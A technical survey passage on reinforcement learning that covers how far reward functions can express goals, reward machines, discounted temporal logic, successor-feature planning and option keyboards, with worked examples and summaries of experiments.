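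The theorem implies that, except in trivial cases, no reward function can express any of these four goals: strict priorities, maximizing the smallest return, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximizing one return subject to a threshold on another.

The forager shows why. Under any reward function, the expected return of a coin flip between A and B is the average of their expected returns, so if A and B tie, the coin flip ties with them. But a user who wants to maximize the smaller average ranks A and B equally and prefers the coin flip to either. Adding running totals to the state doesn't help, because the same argument applies to any score given to whole trips.

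With strict priorities, the user prefers B to D but also prefers any mix of A and D to B, however small A's share. As that share approaches 0, the mix's expected return approaches D's, so D would have to score at least as much as B.

These results require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If only the best policy matters, the designer can make any deterministic policy optimal by rewarding exactly the actions it takes, but must already know what those actions are. Skalse and Abate add that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones. This is a good reason to care about the ranking, but a reward that gets a few comparisons wrong may still be good enough. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose by using the closest available reward.

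A cautious user might prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A concave utility, such as the square root of the return, would express this preference. But Skalse and Abate prove in their second theorem that if two reward functions rank all sequences of states and actions identically and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The square root preserves the original ranking but does not have this form, so no per-step reward can have it as its return.

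The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that can't happen in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that the limit can disappear if each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then determines what the agent has already earned. They object that designing a reward for such an environment would require detailed knowledge of it. But the designer can add running totals to the state without knowing the dynamics, so for risk over a single episode, the limit seems easier to get around than they suggest.

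More expressive ways to specify goals tend to be harder to optimize. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms and argue that none is both among the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques.

### Several timescales at once

Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need all three kinds of utility at once. Their example is exposure to a toxic substance, which can do harm through one large dose, a month's total or a long-run average.

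In their simulation, an employer assigns three employees to three tasks every day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. An employee's daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity plus noise, with a minimum of 0. On the most toxic task, employees 1, 2 and 3 therefore receive about 17.5, 28 and 56. Each employee's utility falls along an S-shaped curve from 1 to 0 as the dose rises, reaching one half at a daily dose of 25 or a monthly dose of 400. Total utility is the sum of the employees' utilities.

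The researchers trained one agent for each kind of utility, using a different algorithm each time, and a fourth agent to maximize the product of all three:

- The agent trained on daily utility mostly kept employees on the tasks that matched their skill.
- The agent trained on the utility of each month rotated them so that each received a total of about 400, sometimes exceeding the daily limit.
- The agent trained on the utility of the averages protected employees 1 and 2 by giving employee 3 the worst task.
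- The agent trained on the product did this even more.

We can check these results by scoring three simple schedules with the paper's formulas, ignoring the noise. Without noise, every month is the same, so the utility of each month equals the utility of the averages:

| Schedule | Average daily utility | Monthly utility | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 always on the most toxic task, employee 3 on the least | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
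| Employees 1, 2 and 3 on the most toxic task for 20, 6 and 4 days | 2.69 | 1.32 | 4.7 |
| Employee 3 always on the most toxic task, employee 2 on the least | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

The daily and monthly utilities are highest for different schedules, which supports the argument that timescales matter. But the balanced schedule, which resembles the one learned by the agent trained on each month, has the lowest monthly utility of the three. The product is also higher for the first schedule than for always giving employee 3 the worst task. This suggests that at least two of the agents had not found the best policy for their own objective, so some of the differences between them may come from the algorithms. Each experiment also used only three random seeds.

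Mertens and colleagues take the treatment of employee 3 as a sign that the employer needs more staff or better protection. That treatment also results from adding up the employees' utilities, which lets the safety of two employees offset the danger to one. If the monthly utility were instead that of the worst-off employee, the three schedules would score 0.08, 0.35 and 0, and the balanced schedule would rank first.

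## Tasks in which order matters

Suppose an agent must fetch a key and then open a door. From its camp, it can make a two-step round trip to either the key or the door, and it has time for two trips. The state records only the agent's location.

Let K be the return from one round trip to the key, and D the return from one round trip to the door. With γ = 0.9, the second trip counts 0.81 times as much as the first:

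| Trips | Return |
|---|---|
| Key, then door | K + 0.81D |
| Door, then key | D + 0.81K |
| Key, then key again | K + 0.81K |

With discounting, the right order beats the wrong order only if K is greater than D, and it beats fetching the key twice only if D is greater than K, so no choice of K and D satisfies both conditions. Without discounting, the right and wrong orders tie at K + D.

Changing the weights or adding features, even one indicator per location, changes K and D, the rewards for visiting the key and the door. But the agent still earns the same D at the door whether or not it has already visited the key.

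The policy needs memory too. An agent that sees only its location can't go from the camp to the key the first time and to the door the second time. The best it can do is pick a direction at random, which gives the right order a quarter of the time.

Both problems disappear if the state records whether the agent has the key. The designer can then reward opening the door while holding the key. Often the state already includes this, because an agent that has picked up a key is carrying it. The limit matters when the state doesn't record what happened earlier, as when a robot has to inspect one room before another.

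### Which tasks a reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks such rewards can express, and define a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
- An ordering of policies. Their expected returns must follow the ordering, which may leave some pairs unranked.
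- An ordering of trajectories of a given length. Their returns must follow the ordering.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, or a partial ordering over trajectories. It proves that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. A linear reward on features of the current step is a Markov reward, so it can't express those tasks either.

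One simple example has two states with the same two actions, left and right, and the user wants the agent to go left in exactly one state. Suppose it is optimal to go left in the first state and right in the second, and also optimal to do the reverse. Then left and right must be equally good in each state, so always going left and always going right are also optimal. This is the earlier goal "exactly one of them", with two states in place of two features.

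Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies can have different returns as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. This makes more tasks expressible. If only "always right" is unacceptable, for example, the designer can reward going right less than going left in each state. The looser requirement doesn't help with "exactly one", because acceptable policies must still be optimal. If one were not, changing its action in some state would give a policy at least as good, and any such change makes it unacceptable.

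Another inexpressible task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state recorded the last move, the designer could reward repeating it.

In a finite environment, a computer can check whether any reward expresses a set of acceptable policies:

1. Compute the expected discounted visits to each state under every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
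3. Search for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and every policy from step 2 a return at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

Returns are visits multiplied by rewards, so step 3 is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A designer with a fixed list of features could run the same test on linear rewards by replacing the visits with feature expectations and solving for the weights. But the designer has to know the environment's dynamics and list the acceptable policies.

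Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies within a set became more different. People rarely want a random set of policies, so these results don't measure how often designers will want a set that rewards can't express.

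They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments when no single reward expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore have no suitable reward, even if each environment has one.

### What other formalisms add

The comparison of 17 formalisms by Subramani and colleagues covers several ways around these limits. Most of them add something different:

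| Formalism | What it adds | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Rewards that depend on a finite summary of the past | Goals whose score jumps after a tiny change in the policy |
| Linear temporal logic | Conditions such as "eventually" and "always", with no time limit | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Long-run average reward | Performance over an unlimited time | Differences that appear only early on |
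| A score for each whole trajectory | Any function of the history | Reaching a 50% chance of some trajectory, with no credit for exceeding 50% |
| A nonlinear function of expected return | Thresholds like that 50% chance | Some goals that reward machines can express |

Linear temporal logic is hard to use for ranking policies because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory, with no degrees of success.

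Subramani and colleagues compare the formalisms only by how they rank policies that depend on the current state alone. In the key example, the best such policy succeeds a quarter of the time. This comparison leaves out much of the practical value of a reward machine, which comes from letting the agent observe the machine's memory as well.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads symbols, such as "key" or "door", and pays rewards. It consists of a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states when a symbol occurs, and a reward for each move. The machine for the key and the door has three states:

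| Machine state | Symbol "key" | Symbol "door" |
|---|---|---|
| No key yet | Move to "has key", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Has key | Stay, reward 0 | Move to "finished", reward 1 |
| Finished | – | – |

If the agent sees both its own state and the machine's, the reward is Markov again, and any ordinary reinforcement learning method can maximize it. As with running totals, this enlarges the state space, here by a factor of three.

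The size of the machine depends on how much of the agent's progress it has to record. Visiting ten places in a fixed order takes 11 machine states, one for each number of places visited so far, from zero to ten. Visiting them in any order takes 1,024 states, one for each possible set of places already visited.

### Planning with a library of policies

An agent that learns a policy for each combined problem has to start again whenever the task changes. *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with successor features. It treats every place where a symbol occurs as an exit, and gives each exit a feature that equals 1 when the agent arrives there and 0 otherwise. A policy's successor features are then the discounted probabilities of reaching each exit before any other.

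The agent learns a convex coverage set for these features once, with SFOLS. For a new task, it only has to find a weight vector for each machine state. The weight on an exit is the value of arriving there while the machine is in that state:

w(u, e) = γ max ψ^π(e, a)·w(u′)

Here *u* is the machine state before the agent arrives at exit *e*, *u′* is the machine state afterwards, and the maximum is over actions *a* and policies π in the library. If arriving at *e* finishes the task, the weight is 1. (The published formula leaves the first γ implicit.)

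Suppose there are two keys. The near key is 2 steps from the camp but 7 from the door. The far key is 3 steps from the camp and 2 from the door, and the door is 5 steps from the camp. With γ = 0.9, the agent sets all the weights to zero and then updates them repeatedly. The first round sets the weight on the door to 1 when the agent has a key. The second sets the weights on the keys, and the third sets the weight on the door when the agent has no key:

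| Machine state | Near key | Far key | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Has key | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1 |

The agent then uses GPI with the weights for the current machine state. At the camp, going to the near key is worth 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.43, and going to the far key is worth 0.9² × 0.81 = 0.66, so it goes to the far key. It reaches the door after 5 steps instead of 9.

Each row is an ordinary linear task, and picking up a key changes only the weight on the door. Even without a key, the door has a fairly high weight because the far key is close to it.

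### When the plan is optimal

Kuric and colleagues prove that the weights converge to the right values and that the resulting policy is optimal, even when outcomes are random. The proof requires:

- a complete convex coverage set with accurate successor features;
- a discount factor below 1;
- symbols that occur only at exits, never two at once, and that the agent always recognizes;
- a task that pays only on completion.

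One policy per exit is enough in a deterministic environment, but not always when outcomes are random, as with the ferry. Kuric and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that moves steadily to the right while a random wind blows it up or down. The agent can finish at either of two goals, and should wait as long as possible before choosing one. Each step gives a reward of −1. An agent with one policy per goal has to choose at the start, and its average return was −22.7. An agent with a convex coverage set, which includes a policy that is indifferent between the goals, averaged −19.7.

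They also tested the method on two grid worlds, with tasks such as "get coffee and mail in any order, then go to an office". They compared it with the Logical Options Framework, which learns one policy per exit, and with Q-learning on the combined states. In both grid worlds, the new method was the first to reach optimal performance, and Q-learning was the slowest. The Logical Options Framework took a longer route than necessary on the coffee-and-mail task because it assumes that each symbol has only one location, and this grid world had two locations each for coffee and mail.

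Planning also took little computation. The first grid world had 225 states, 4 exits and 15 policies in the convex coverage set. For each machine state, one round of planning goes through 4 × 15 = 60 combinations of exit and policy. The Logical Options Framework needs 225 × 4 = 900 combinations of state and option. In the office environment, the figures are 72 and 726.

But learning the library can take a lot of training, because convex coverage sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. The first grid world needed 15 policies for only 4 exits. Kuric and colleagues suggest either stopping early with a partial set and accepting a bounded loss, or splitting the environment into parts with fewer exits.

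### Longer formulas

The library doesn't depend on the formula, so a longer formula makes only the planning harder. The work per round grows in proportion to the number of machine states. Visiting ten places in any order therefore takes about a hundred times as much work per round as visiting them in a fixed order. The number of rounds grows too, because values spread backwards from the finish by one exit per round.

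Errors can also build up. The weight on the first exit is a product of predictions for all the later stages, so if each prediction is 5% too high, the weight is about 63% too high after ten stages. This doesn't affect the agent's choice if every route is overestimated equally, but it can make the agent choose the wrong route if the errors differ.

Kuric and colleagues report averages over three tasks, which don't show how much performance falls in practice as formulas get longer. They point out that a neural network trained with the whole formula as input may adapt better to tasks with many symbols. But such a network chooses the next subgoal without explicit planning, so it may choose badly, and its plan is harder to inspect.

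### Skill machines

Skill machines, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues introduced in 2024, combine a reward machine with the Boolean task algebra. As Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe the method, in each machine state the agent plans over the reward machine to find a logical condition to satisfy next, such as "coffee and no decorations broken". It composes a skill for that condition from values it has already learned, then follows the skill until the symbols change and it moves to the next machine state. To handle prohibitions, the agent's state also records which constraints it has violated.

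This makes it easy to require several things at once in a stage, whereas Kuric and colleagues assume that symbols never occur together. However, each skill optimizes only for the current condition. If the condition is "key", the agent takes the near key and reaches the door four steps late. Skill machines also inherit the algebra's problems with random outcomes.

In 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof applied their set-based shortcut to skill machines. Skill machines already learned only two extended value functions, so the shortcut saved time only when composing skills. On four tasks in an office grid world, it composed skills faster than the original method, with almost the same success rates. Learning additional base tasks didn't improve the final results. They reached the same conclusions with a simulated robot that had continuous movements and three symbols to track.

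### Temporal logic with discounting

The designer can write a formula in linear temporal logic instead of drawing the machine by hand. This logic adds operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". For example, the formula for the task with the key is "eventually (key and eventually door)".

Goals written in ordinary temporal logic are hard to learn from experience. Suppose the goal is never to fall in a river. A policy with no chance of falling in scores 1, but one with a 0.1% chance at each step scores 0, because the agent will eventually fall in. If the agent doesn't know how small the chance might be, no fixed number of trials is enough to tell these policies apart reliably.

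Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version that makes distant events count for less. With a discount factor λ below 1, a formula has a value between 0 and 1:

| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| Eventually p | λⁿ, if p first becomes true after n steps |
| Always p | 1 − λⁿ, if p first becomes false after n steps |
| Not f | 1 minus the value of f |
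| f or g | The larger of the two values |
| f and g | The smaller of the two values |

With λ = 0.99, the policy with the 0.1% chance of falling in now scores about 0.91 on average, close to the safe policy's 1. Alur and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for any such formula without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

If every operator uses the same λ, the designer can also turn the formula into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value. A reward of 1 − λ on every step, forever, has a return of 1. The machine for "food now" therefore gives a reward of 1 − λ on every step if the first step yields food, and 0 otherwise. To negate a formula, the designer replaces each reward *c* with 1 − λ − *c*, and the machine stays the same size.

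"Or" needs more memory because the return has to equal the larger of two returns, and it may not be clear for some time which one that will be. The combined machine therefore runs both original machines together and stores the difference between their totals, rescaled to offset the discounting. When one machine's lead reaches 1, the other can't catch up, so the combined machine stops running the one that is behind.

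If both parts of "food now or water next" turn out to be true and λ = 0.9, then after one step "food now" has earned 0.1 and "water next" nothing, so the rescaled lead is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Both then earn 0.1 per step, but rescaling makes the lead grow until it reaches 1 after 22 steps. The construction needs 22 machine states for this case alone, or 459 with λ = 0.99. A designer could shorten this example by hand, since the winner is obvious after two steps. "And" needs as many states, because the construction builds it from "or" and "not". "Eventually" works like a long chain of "or"s, one for each step at which the event might happen.

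If temporal operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, so no finite machine can represent it. Ordinary temporal logic avoids this problem, but translating a formula into a deterministic automaton can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

Discounting can also hide mistakes. "Always stay at the camp, and eventually leave it" is a contradiction in ordinary logic. In the discounted version, an agent with λ = 0.99 gets a value of about 0.5 by staying for 69 steps and then leaving. A designer who wrote the contradiction by accident would get a strange policy and no warning that the goal was contradictory.

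### Writing the formula and recognizing its symbols

All these methods need someone to write the task down precisely, and small differences in a formula can change the task. "Eventually key and eventually door" allows either order, while "eventually (key and eventually door)" requires the agent to reach the door after it has the key. The second formula still lets the agent try the door before it has the key, as long as it returns to the door later. If trying the door early would set off an alarm, the designer also has to add "not door until key".

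The agent also needs a way to detect which symbols are true. Kuric et al. and Alur et al. assume that it always knows. If a camera mistakes a coat hook for a key, the machine moves to "has key" and the weight on the door rises to 1. The agent then goes to the locked door, and nothing in the machine sends it back for the key. If errors are independent, a detector that is right 95% of the time would get through a task with ten symbols without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

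## Changing the weights from state to state

The planning method of Kuric and colleagues gives the agent a separate weight vector for each stage of a task. The option keyboard, which Barreto and colleagues first presented in 2019, lets a learned controller choose a new weight vector in any state. If ω(s) is the vector that the controller picks in state *s*, the agent's policy is

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·ω(s)

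This is the GPI rule with ω(s) in place of the task's weights *w*. A controller that outputs *w* in every state reproduces GPI, so the best controller does at least as well as GPI. The agent can learn a controller by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's reward, with weight vectors as the actions.

The name comes from an analogy by Richard Sutton, in which each old policy is a piano key and a weight vector that combines several policies is a chord. An agent that uses plain GPI keeps the same weight vector in every state, which is like playing one chord throughout.

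### Solving the fork

At the fork, GPI with the food and water policies earned 1 and missed the best plan, which is to take road C and then the mixed exit. The option keyboard can earn the full 1.44 with the same two policies. The task still gives both goods a weight of 1, but the controller picks (−1, −1) at the fork:

| First action | Score if the food policy follows | Score if the water policy follows |
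|---|---|---|
| Road A | −1 | −1 |
| Road B | −1 | −1 |
| Road C | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Road C scores highest because it delays the penalty by a step. At the junction, the controller switches the weights to (1, 1), and GPI takes the mixed exit.

Any two negative weights would have selected road C. With a discount factor of 1, however, no weights would rank road C above both road A and road B, because the food policy would value road C the same as road A, and the water policy would value it the same as road B.

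In earlier sections, the weight vector represented what the user wanted. Here, the reward used to train the controller defines the goal, and the controller outputs whatever weights make GPI take a useful action. The weights can therefore be (−1, −1), which earlier would have meant that the forager dislikes food and water, even while it is on its way to collect both.

Barreto and colleagues say their approach works "in the space of intentions", because it combines goals instead of policies. That description fits a single chord, since an agent that follows (1, −1) seeks one thing and avoids another. But the fork shows that we can't infer the agent's overall goal from the chords it plays.

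### Foraging with limits

In the 2019 version, each choice of weights can last several steps. The agent has an extra action, "terminate", which GPI scores like any other. The agent follows GPI under the current weights until "terminate" scores highest, and then the controller chooses weights again. The controller learns from the discounted reward collected between choices. For example, if a chord lasts three steps and earns a reward of 2 on the last one, then with γ = 0.9 the controller receives 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 and discounts the value of its next choice by 0.9³ = 0.729.

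Barreto and colleagues tested this in their foraging grid world. Each food item contained one unit of the first nutrient, one unit of the second, or one of each, and the agent's stock of each nutrient fell by 0.05 units per step. They trained one policy per nutrient. The features penalized every step after the agent picked up an item, so each chord ended at the pickup.

One scenario included the nutrient that is good until the agent holds 5 units, then harmful. The controller receives the agent's stock as input, so it can seek this nutrient below the limit and switch to (1, −1) above it. If the agent is one unit over the limit, its stock takes 20 steps to fall back. A controller that could choose only (1, 0) or (0, 1) improved considerably when the researchers added (1, −1). It also learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning, which chose each movement directly.

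When both nutrients had a limit, the controller that could choose only between the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) did very badly. Both choices made the agent pick up another item, so it spent most of each episode over the limits. Adding any vector with a negative weight helped a lot, but adding (1, 1) did not. The improved controllers still only matched Q-learning.

In two other scenarios, the second nutrient was harmful below 5 units or above an upper limit, and especially valuable in between. Across all scenarios, a controller with all eight weight vectors generally matched or outperformed both Q-learning and the controller with only two. The researchers never retrained the two nutrient policies, but they had to train a new controller for each scenario.

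A designer who knows where the limit is could add the features described earlier instead of using the keyboard, whose controller has to learn the limit by trial and error.

A second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that earned a reward only when it reached a target, which then moved. Three policies made the robot walk in directions 120 degrees apart, and a controller picked a direction every eight steps. This agent learned much faster than one that controlled the robot's eight joints directly. A controller with eight directions to choose from learned more slowly than one with four, but performed better in the end.

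### Finding a library for the keyboard

The 2019 paper left open which policies to learn. Option Keyboard Basis, the 2025 method from Alegre and colleagues, answers this for linear tasks. Its controller receives the task's weights as well as the state, so a single controller can handle every linear task. The method works as follows:

1. Train a policy for one task, such as the one with equal weights.
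2. Train the controller on a set of corner weights, chosen much as in SFOLS.
3. Test whether the keyboard can express an optimal policy for each remaining corner weight. If it can, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy for one of the tasks that failed, add it to the library, remove any redundant policies and return to step 2.

The test in step 3 doesn't require the optimal policy. It uses the advantage of each action, which is how much the agent would gain by taking that action once and then following the controller again:

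A(s, a) = E[r + γV(s₁)] − V(s)

Here V is the expected return from following the controller. If the controller has finished learning and some action still has a positive advantage, the keyboard can't express an optimal policy with its current library.

In the fork example, suppose the discount factor is 1, the forager has the food and water policies, and the weights are (1, 1). If the forager breaks ties in favour of roads A and B, it earns 1. At the junction, the controller would take the mixed exit and earn 1.6. Road C therefore has an advantage of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and the method adds a policy for this task. Under that policy, road C yields (0.8, 0.8), so the forager now chooses road C when the weights are (1, 1).

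Alegre and colleagues prove that the final keyboard is optimal for every linear task with non-negative weights, and that its library is never larger than a convex coverage set. At the original fork, with γ = 0.9, the convex coverage set has three policies, but any one of them is enough for the keyboard. For example, with the food policy alone, weights of (1, 0) select road A, (0, 1) select road B and (−1, −1) select road C. GPI could also work with one policy, but only the one that takes the mixed exit.

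The saving isn't guaranteed. The paper gives the example of an environment of separate corridors, where different weights require different corridors and the library may have to be as large as the convex coverage set.

The proof assumes that every new policy is optimal and that training finds an optimal controller whenever the library allows one. In practice, the researchers estimate advantages from stored experience and add a policy for the task with the largest average positive advantage. A positive estimate could also come from a prediction error or a controller that needs more training, so the method may add unnecessary policies.

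The keyboard can be less sensitive than GPI to errors in the successor features. GPI has to use the task's weights, so an overestimate can lead it to the wrong action. The keyboard's controller learns from actual rewards and can compensate by choosing different weights, as long as some weight vector ranks the right action first.

### Which nonlinear tasks the keyboard can solve

The keyboard can also solve some tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features. Alegre and colleagues prove that their library is sufficient for such a task if, in every state, the task's optimal action is also optimal for some linear task, which can differ from state to state.

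The request for at least 3 units each of food and water illustrates both when this condition holds and when it fails. Suppose first that the forager chooses among the four trips with a single action and can't switch trips later. Only trip C meets the request, and no weights except (0, 0) make it a best trip, so the request falls outside the theorem. No controller can select C either, because it makes only one decision and has no useful weights to choose for it. Adding policies wouldn't help, since what each trip brings back doesn't depend on the policy followed afterward.

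Now suppose a trip lasts ten steps. The forager starts at either the orchard or the spring, collects one unit per step at either place, and needs two steps to walk between them. Ten steps at the orchard give trip A's totals, and ten at the spring give trip B's. Four steps at the orchard, two steps of walking and four steps at the spring give trip C's.

The controller can now produce trip C by using weights of (1, 0) for the first four steps and (0, 1) for the rest. Each action is optimal for a linear task, so the theorem applies, even though no fixed weights would produce this trip. The controller has to know when to switch, so the state must record the time or the amounts collected so far. To train the controller, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end of any trip that meets the request.

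The agent can therefore use the keyboard to meet some thresholds on totals, but only those it can reach through a series of choices that weights can select. Changing the weights doesn't give the agent a memory, so tasks in which order matters may still need something like a reward machine.

Alegre and colleagues show that the keyboard cannot solve every task whose reward is a weighted sum with weights that depend on the state, even though the controller could output those same weights. In their example, the agent makes one choice among four actions, as in the single-action version of the forager's problem. The keyboard can fail because GPI uses the current weights to score everything the agent will collect later, and the true weights may be different by then.

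If every state has at least one nonzero feature, these state-dependent weights can express any reward that depends only on the state. The keyboard is therefore limited by the actions it can select, and it may be unable to maximize a reward even when that reward is easy to express.

The theorem also covers only linear tasks with non-negative weights, so it may not apply when the forager has to walk around a harmful item. The controller can output negative weights, however, so it may still succeed, as it did in the foraging experiment. In their discussion of utility over different timescales, Mertens and colleagues say the keyboard solves only some classes of nonlinear rewards.

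### Experiments with Option Keyboard Basis

Alegre and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with 15 random seeds each:

| Environment | Reward features | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| A cart that mines two ores | Amount of each ore delivered, fuel used | Linear |
| A car on a busy highway | Speed, driving in the right lane, lane changes | Linear |
| A robot arm that moves a block | Distance to each of 2, 4, 6 or 8 targets | Linear |
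| A grid with two types of item | Items of each type collected | Nonlinear |

Option Keyboard Basis and SFOLS received the same amount of experience per round, but Option Keyboard Basis had to use half of it to train the controller, which left less for learning policies. It still outperformed SFOLS on all the linear tasks, and came close to the best possible return in the mining task with only two or three policies. With the robot arm, its margin over SFOLS was much larger for eight targets than for two. Its total computing time was similar or lower because it had fewer policies to learn and evaluate.

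A version that chose its training tasks at random also did well in the mining task but did worse than the full method in the highway task. In the robot arm task, its performance got closer to the full method's as the number of targets rose. The researchers suggest that more features make the keyboard more expressive, so the choice of policies matters less.

In one highway run, the task rewarded both speed and driving in the right lane. For the first ten steps, other cars blocked the right lane, and the agent used a policy that drove fast. The controller then changed the weights, the agent used a second policy to move right, and ten steps later it returned to the first policy to speed up. During the first ten steps, the weights hardly changed even though the car's actions changed constantly, which helps explain why a controller can be easier to learn than a policy that chooses every action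 itself.

In the nonlinear task, the agent had to collect all five items of one type before any of the other. The grid showed which items were left, so the controller could detect when to change its weights. The researchers built the Option Keyboard Basis library using linear tasks, then trained a controller on the new task's reward. They compared this controller with one that used the independent policies of Alver and Precup, which had already been shown to speed up learning on nonlinear tasks. Both controllers solved the task, but the one with the Option Keyboard Basis library learned faster. A deep Q-learning agent trained from scratch failed.

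This transfer still required learning, so it was not zero-shot. For a linear task, the user can give a new weight vector to the trained controller, which can then act immediately. A nonlinear task has no such vector, so the user has to supply a reward function and let a controller learn from it. The library makes that learning faster.

### A keyboard with learned features

Option Keyboard Basis also needs someone to choose the reward features. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) learns them from data without rewards. Its features are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states lead to which. The first few eigenvectors vary smoothly across the environment, so weighted sums of them can approximate smooth rewards but blur sharp differences in reward between neighbouring states.

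Their method trains a universal successor features approximator on these features, which provides a policy for every weight vector. A controller then picks a weight vector, the agent follows the corresponding policy for five steps, and the controller picks again. It learns from the task's reward over 200,000 steps. The table compares it with using the best-fitting weights throughout, and with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns each task from scratch:

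| Simulated robot | Change from fixed weights, 1 feature | Change from fixed weights, 10 features | Change from fixed weights, 50 features | Return during training relative to TD3, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | +14,701% | +15% | 0% | 1.3 times |
| Quadruped | 0% | +3% | +26% | 2.9 times |
| Walker | +1,399% | +447% | +72% | 2.1 times |

Each figure is an average over four tasks, with 30 runs per task. With one feature, the controller can choose only between a policy that increases it and one that decreases it. On most cheetah and walker tasks, switching between the two still did far better than following either one alone. The largest percentages mostly reflect how badly the fixed weights did. The comparison with TD3 also leaves out the data used to learn the features and policies.

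On some tasks, the controller did worse than fixed weights. With 50 features, its return for making the cheetah walk backwards was 20% lower. Chandrasekar and Machado mainly blame the fixed length of five steps. But whatever the length, the controller could have matched the fixed weights by picking them every time. A more likely reason is that 200,000 steps were not enough to find good values for 50 weights.

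They also compared their method with Option Keyboard Basis on a grid where the agent had to collect items in a fixed order. Their agent learned its features from a random walk, while Option Keyboard Basis used hand-made features for the items. Over 30 runs, the version that could choose any weight vector performed nearly as well as Option Keyboard Basis, and the gap narrowed with training. A version limited to a finite set of policies did worse with more features, because errors built up as it combined them.
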